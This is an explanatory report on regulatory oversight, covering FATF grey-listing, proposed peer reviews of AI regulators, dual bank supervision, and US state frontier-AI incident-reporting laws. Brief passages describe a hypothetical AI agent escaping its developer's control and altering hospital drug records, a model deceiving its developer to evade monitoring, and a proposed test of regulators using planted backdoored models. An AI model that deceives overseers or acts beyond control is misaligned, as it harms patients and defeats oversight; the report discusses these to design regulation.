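The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering, can put more pressure on countries than the FSB can. Its reviewers grade countries on 40 recommendations. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and gives each a set of tasks to complete. It puts a few others, such as North Korea, on a "black list" and asks its members to take measures against them.

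Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors often treat a listed country as risky. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that listing reduced the money flowing in from abroad by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found evidence of a smaller effect. In records from SWIFT, the bank messaging network, listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. Countries tend to be listed when they already have other problems, so neither study can completely isolate the effect of the list.

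Countries do change their laws under the threat of being listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime faster than unlisted ones. South Africa passed two laws in December 2022 in the hope of avoiding the list. The FATF listed it anyway in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after the country had completed 22 tasks.

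Critics complain that the system rewards compliance on paper. The FATF has graded results as well as laws since 2013, and its own figures from 2022 support the critics. Countries had satisfactorily adopted 76% of its recommendations, up from 36% a decade earlier. About half of the countries had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were doing this effectively.

A government can also use the reviewers' demands for its own purposes. In 2020 Türkiye passed a law that it presented as a response to the FATF. The law gave the interior ministry new powers over charities and other associations, including the power to suspend their staff. Human rights groups said this went far beyond what the FATF had asked for. A reviewer of AI regulation who recommended tighter control of harmful content might likewise help a government that wanted to censor its critics.

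The list works badly against the most powerful countries. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. Congress passed a law to fix this, and the FATF raised the grade in 2024. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted American companies from the new reporting requirement. The United States could reverse the reform with little harm to itself because investors were not going to abandon the country over the issue.

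The proposal to certify countries' AI rules, which borrows from the FATF, would run into the same problem with the United States and China.

### What reviewers would ask an AI regulator

An AI peer review should examine the regulator's work rather than particular models, because developers could replace those models before a nine-month review was finished. Even if they did, it would be useful to know whether officials can get access to a model, understand it and act on what they find.

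| What reviewers would ask for | What they could learn | What secrecy might block |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's legal powers and internal rules | Whether it can test an unreleased model and stop its release | Rules on classified testing |
| Staff numbers, skills and previous employers | Whether it depends on developers for expertise | The identities of intelligence officers |
| Complete files on five models, which the reviewers choose | Whether officials followed up on worrying results | Trade secrets and details of tests for hacking or weapons |
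| A dated log of incidents | How many the developers reported, and how many officials learned of from the news | Software flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Warnings sent to foreign authorities | Whether they arrived in time to be useful | Intelligence sources |

The reviewers should choose the files themselves, since a regulator would offer its best work. They should also talk to victims and outside researchers. A questionnaire alone would produce flattering answers, like those the Financial Stability Board (FSB) received on crypto-assets.

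The reviewers could go further and test the regulator's testers. They would prepare ten versions of a small model, each with a hidden fault, such as inserting security holes into code when a certain word appears. They would mix these with ten sound versions and ask the regulator to find the faulty ones. Including sound versions would show whether the regulator was simply rejecting everything.

A regulator that found six faults out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the result would be only a rough guide. But a regulator that found only one would clearly need help. Using small models built for the exercise would also avoid exposing a developer's secrets.

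Military secrecy would be the biggest obstacle in the United States. Foreign reviewers would not see the classified hacking benchmark, and officials might not tell them how many models had failed. The reviewers could still ask whether someone independent of the testing team checks the results, and how long officials take to act on a failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs similar reviews. At a government's invitation, it sends foreign experts to examine how the country regulates civilian nuclear safety, and the reviews exclude weapons.

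The FSB's handbook has a useful way to handle less sensitive secrets. Only named team members and staff can see confidential material, and they must be bound by a duty of confidentiality. The full membership decides what to delete from the published report. For AI, members could allow the deletion of details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. They should not let the reviewed government decide alone, because it could hide an embarrassing failure by claiming that the details are dangerous.

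Such reviews would not need many people. The FSB expects each member of a country team to spend about five or six weeks on a review. Ten reviews a year, with four people spending six weeks on each, would take 240 person-weeks, or roughly five full-time jobs. But the same few specialists are also needed to test models. Follow-up would also have to be faster than the FSB's. A regulator with a serious weakness should report back in about six months, because several generations of models would come out during a two-year wait.

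### The closest existing exercises

Nothing in AI yet matches a full peer review of a regulator. The joint tests by the network of AI institutes come closest to the exercise with planted faults. However, the tests do not cover whether a government acts on the results, and the institutes do not grade each other.

In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, began to publish AI developers' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow a G7 code of conduct. This resembles the second step of an FSB review, but the answers come from companies and no outside team verifies them. The OECD has also reviewed national AI policies. Its 2024 review of Germany drew on interviews and covered topics such as research, skills and computing power in much more detail than whether officials could catch a dangerous model. UNESCO, the UN's cultural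 and scientific agency, helps governments assess how ready they are to apply its ethical principles for AI, but these assessments rely heavily on the countries themselves.

A peer review would influence governments more if they agreed to accept another country's safety tests only when its regulator had a passing grade. Suppose a developer sells a model in six countries, and each requires a test that costs $2 million. If all six accept the home authority's test, the developer pays $2 million instead of $12 million. The developer would then have a reason to lobby for a competent home authority, even if its government did not care about foreign criticism. This would work only if the other countries had the power to require tests and the experts to carry them out when the home authority failed its review.

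Britain would be a sensible country to review first, because it coordinates the network of AI institutes and will lead the G20 in 2027. It could invite foreign officials to examine its AI Security Institute. They would probably find skilled testers who have no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

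## Whether several agencies in one country catch more or miss more

Britain's AI testers work in one organisation, while several others have the power to fine companies. The United States divides the work even more widely, among federal agencies and the states. Supporters of such arrangements argue that a second agency catches what the first one misses. Critics expect each agency to leave the hard cases to the others, and companies to move to whichever agency is most lenient.

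Several agencies can catch more than one or miss more, depending on how they react to each other. If one agency working alone would miss a dangerous fault 30% of the time, two working independently would both miss it only 9% of the time. But if each relaxed because it counted on the other, and its own chance of missing the fault rose to 55%, both would miss it about 30% of the time, so the second agency would add cost without improving safety.

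### Two examiners for the same bank

An American bank can get its licence, or charter, from the federal government or from a state. A bank with a state charter has two supervisors, the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Examiners from both supervisors go through the bank's loans, question its managers and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. A worse rating can raise the bank's insurance premium and block a merger.

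Simply comparing state and federal ratings would be misleading, because banks choose their charters. If weak banks preferred lenient regulators, those regulators might give many bad ratings and look strict.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing each bank with itself under state and federal examiners, whom a 1994 law lets take turns. Examinations come every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, regardless of the bank's health, so federal examiners are no more likely than state ones to arrive in a bad year for the bank. The paper uses examinations from 1996 to 2010. Only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation, and most of them are small.

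| | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Share of downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Share of all upgrades | 45% | 55% |

On average, banks' ratings fell after federal examinations and partly recovered after state ones. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. After a federal examination, banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, though their lending grew at the same rate. Some banks began putting their accounts in order in the six months before federal examiners arrived, so the difference in strictness may be larger than the ratings show.

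The later record suggests that the federal examiners were not simply too harsh. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. Banks whose federal ratings had been unusually harsh compared with their state ratings were more likely to get into serious trouble later. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher risk of such trouble, so a risk of 5 in 100 would become 7 in 100. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this does not prove that state leniency caused the trouble.

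The study found two main reasons for the leniency. State examiners went easier on banks when the local economy was weak, and a one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap by about half. States that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners were also more lenient. The study found no sign of corruption, and examiners in lenient states were less likely to move on to jobs in finance.

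The state regulators' association, CSBS (2012), commented on an early version, disputing some of the data and complaining that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve. The complaint about bias is reasonable, especially since bank ratings are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. But the fixed schedule left the researchers little room to favour one side.

Before state and federal examiners began taking turns, both examined a bank in every cycle. After the change, the banks' ratings became milder than those of similar banks with federal charters. So the second agency seems to have helped most when both examined a bank in the same cycle. Taking turns saved the banks and the agencies money, but half the time only the milder agency examined a bank.

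### Countrywide chooses a new regulator

Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender in the United States, could choose its next examiner, unlike the banks that Agarwal and colleagues studied. Until 2007, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees banks with federal charters, supervised Countrywide's bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised its parent company. The OCC was examining more closely how Countrywide valued houses, and the Federal Reserve disliked a type of mortgage that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew.

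Countrywide then applied to become a thrift, a savings bank that specialises in home loans. This put both the bank and its parent under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) from 12 March 2007. The company said it wanted a single main regulator, according to National Mortgage News, and its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the change suited its focus on property lending. Wanting one regulator instead of two is reasonable, but the OTS was also more lenient. HousingWire reported that Countrywide's former regulators made it record a loss immediately when it eased the terms of a loan, while the OTS did not if Countrywide could persuade it that the house was still worth enough.

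The OTS lived on fees from the companies it supervised, and a 2008 news report, *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices*, called Countrywide "a lucrative catch". *Neglect and Inaction*, by the Center for Responsible Lending, a campaign group, accused both the OTS and the OCC of treating banks as customers and holding back for fear of losing them. Countrywide had made many of its worst loans before it switched to the OTS, so the OTS did not cause its collapse, but a stricter regulator might have made it admit its losses sooner. Bank of America bought the failing company in 2008.

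Washington Mutual, another OTS thrift, failed that September with about $300 billion of assets. If JPMorgan Chase had not bought the bank, its failure would have used up the whole deposit insurance fund. The second agency, the FDIC, had noticed more. It thought the bank was in worse shape than the OTS did and pressed for a lower rating, but the OTS resisted and the FDIC could not easily overrule it. A congressional investigation largely blamed the failure on delay caused by the two agencies' inconsistent oversight.

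Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, partly because of these failures, and the OCC took over most of its work in July 2011. Lenders kept some ability to shop for regulators, although the New England Real Estate Journal wrote that the Act had ended it. Agarwal and colleagues mention reports that many small banks moved from federal to state charters after the merger.

### Three state laws and the attempts to override them

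AI developers cannot change regulators this way. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a company could escape it only by keeping its frontier models out of New York. The state also charges large developers for the cost of supervising them, but its officials, unlike those at the OTS, need not worry that a developer will take its fees to another regulator.

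California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

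| | Who receives incident reports | Maximum fine | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Strong protection for whistleblowers |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The office can add reporting rules |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

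The one choice developers have is to follow a federal standard instead of a state's own rules on incident reports. Each state can allow this by designating a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as its rules. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the developer might then send California nothing. New York would still receive a copy of every report. Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits.

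The bank study points to a risk in California's version, because state and federal examiners applied identical rules and still reached different results. A federal standard could match SB 53 word for word, but the officials who receive the reports might do little with them. California could still sue a developer that broke the federal standard, but it might not learn of the violation in time.

In AI, the lenient agency could well be a federal one. State bank examiners were lenient because they worried about the local economy, and federal agencies could be lenient because the White House worries about American leadership in AI. An agency close to the industry will not always protect it. California has the most AI jobs to lose, yet its attorney general was the one who sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

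The White House has tried to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, so a full override would have to come from the courts or Congress. Two drafts in Congress would go further:

- A House draft from June, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, adds that the draft would write existing federal AI programmes into law.
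- A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Supporters of an override say one national rule would spare companies from following up to 50 different ones. This argument is stronger against future state laws than against the present three, which are nearly the same. A safety group objected that the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft offers more in return, since no state can block a model under these three laws. Even so, Congress would be wise to keep the state laws until the federal agency has its staff and powers. Otherwise, there could be a period when nobody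 has to report anything.

### What the coordinating bodies can compel

Federal agencies also divide oversight of AI. The Commerce Department reviews new models, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive customers. The president's task force is supposed to coordinate this work.

In the EU, each country chooses which of its authorities will oversee products such as the Munich hiring tool. Some countries rely mainly on one agency. Ireland chose to use 15 existing authorities, with a central office to coordinate them.

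Britain's competition, communications and data protection regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the financial conduct regulator joined in 2021. The four regulators compare plans, do joint research and have experimented with giving companies one informal answer to a question that concerns several regulators.

| Device | What it can make agencies do | What it can make companies do |
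|---|---|---|
| US task force | What the president can already order them to do | Nothing by itself; it relies on pledges |
| European AI Board, where member states meet | Nothing; it advises | Nothing |
| EU safeguard procedure | Accept the Commission's ruling on a national ban | Withdraw a product across the EU, through national authorities |
| UK forum | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the EU's safeguard procedure can settle a disagreement. If Germany banned the hiring tool and France objected within three months, the European Commission would have to decide whether the ban was justified. If it was, every member state would have to restrict the tool, and if not, Germany would have to lift the ban. The data protection board that overruled Ireland settles disputes in much the same way, except that national regulators vote on the outcome instead of the Commission deciding it.

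Britain's response to Grok shows how separate agencies can help even without such a procedure. The communications regulator, Ofcom, could investigate the sexualised pictures on X, but said its powers did not cover pictures people made with the separate Grok app. In February the data protection regulator opened an investigation into how X and xAI had used people's personal data. A single regulator with only Ofcom's powers would have missed part of the problem. But if both regulators had preferred to wait, the forum could not have made either of them act.

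### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, a developer in San Francisco learns that it has lost control of an AI agent. The agent, which runs on a model the company already sells, has broken into a Munich hospital's computers and changed its drug records, and a patient has died after receiving the wrong dose. The developer also operates in New York and has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code sets reporting deadlines in days, while the AI Act requires a report only "without undue delay".

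| Who must hear | By when | What makes the incident reportable |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable authority, such as the police, under both state laws | 9 a.m. on 2 February | An imminent risk of death or serious injury, if other patients are still in danger |
| New York's AI office | 9 a.m. on 4 February | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury |
| The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 February for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 6 February for a serious cybersecurity breach, or 11 February for a death | The harm itself, whether or not the developer lost control |
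| California's Office of Emergency Services | 16 February | The same as in New York |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which senators considered in May, the developer would have to tell two more offices by 4 February if it also operated in Illinois. The hospital would itself have to tell a German data protection authority within 72 hours if the changes to its records put patients at risk.

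The reporting periods may start at different times. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) starts the 72 hours once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The EU's code counts from when the developer learns that its model was involved. If engineers saw strong evidence on Monday but confirmed the incident only on Thursday, New York's deadline would already have arrived, while California might accept Thursday as the first day.

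California and New York define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, but the EU's definition of a serious incident is quite different.

| Event | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days under the code |
| An agent does $20 million of damage, and nobody is hurt | No report, unless it also deceived its developer | Probably a report, for serious harm to property |
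| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring but does no harm | Report, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Probably no report |
| A chatbot's medical advice leads to one death | Probably no report | Report within ten days |

The state laws would therefore miss some serious events. Property damage counts as a catastrophe only above $1 billion, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and probably cost far less than $1 billion, so California could have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's rules could miss a model that hides its behaviour from its developer but has not yet done any damage. Each set of rules covers cases that the other could miss.

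### One reporting point or several?

The case for a single reporting point is strongest in the first hours after an incident. The engineers who understand the incident also have to stop it, and they should not spend that time filling in separate forms for several agencies. Each agency that receives a report also needs someone who can understand it, and such people are scarce. With a single reporting point, foreign authorities would also know whom to call.

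American banks already work this way for serious computer failures. Since 2022 they have had to notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours, rather than every agency with an interest. This is simple for the bank, but the other agencies depend on that regulator to tell them.

The case for having several agencies receive reports is that a single office can withhold a report or fail to act on it. The Bank of England did not tell the Federal Reserve what it knew about BCCI's loans, and the OTS was slower than the FDIC to accept that Washington Mutual was in trouble. If only a federal office received reports about AI, a president who wanted to protect the industry could tell it to do nothing. State attorneys general do not work for the president, and most are elected. Different agencies also notice different things. New York's financial regulator might recognise a threat to banks that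 an emergency office in Sacramento would overlook.

Governments could get most of both benefits with one form that goes to every relevant agency at once. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar system for cybersecurity and data breaches, in which a single online entry point would pass each report to the authorities responsible. New York takes a similar approach by requiring copies of federal reports. For AI, the form would have to cover every event that any of the laws covers, including stolen weights and deception, and the whole form would be due by the shortest deadline in those laws. As with warnings to foreign authorities, the first report should leave out details that could help an attacker.

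Like the members of a supervisory college, the agencies would still have to agree beforehand on who leads. The leader should tell the others within a few days what it has done, so that they can investigate or sue if it has done nothing.
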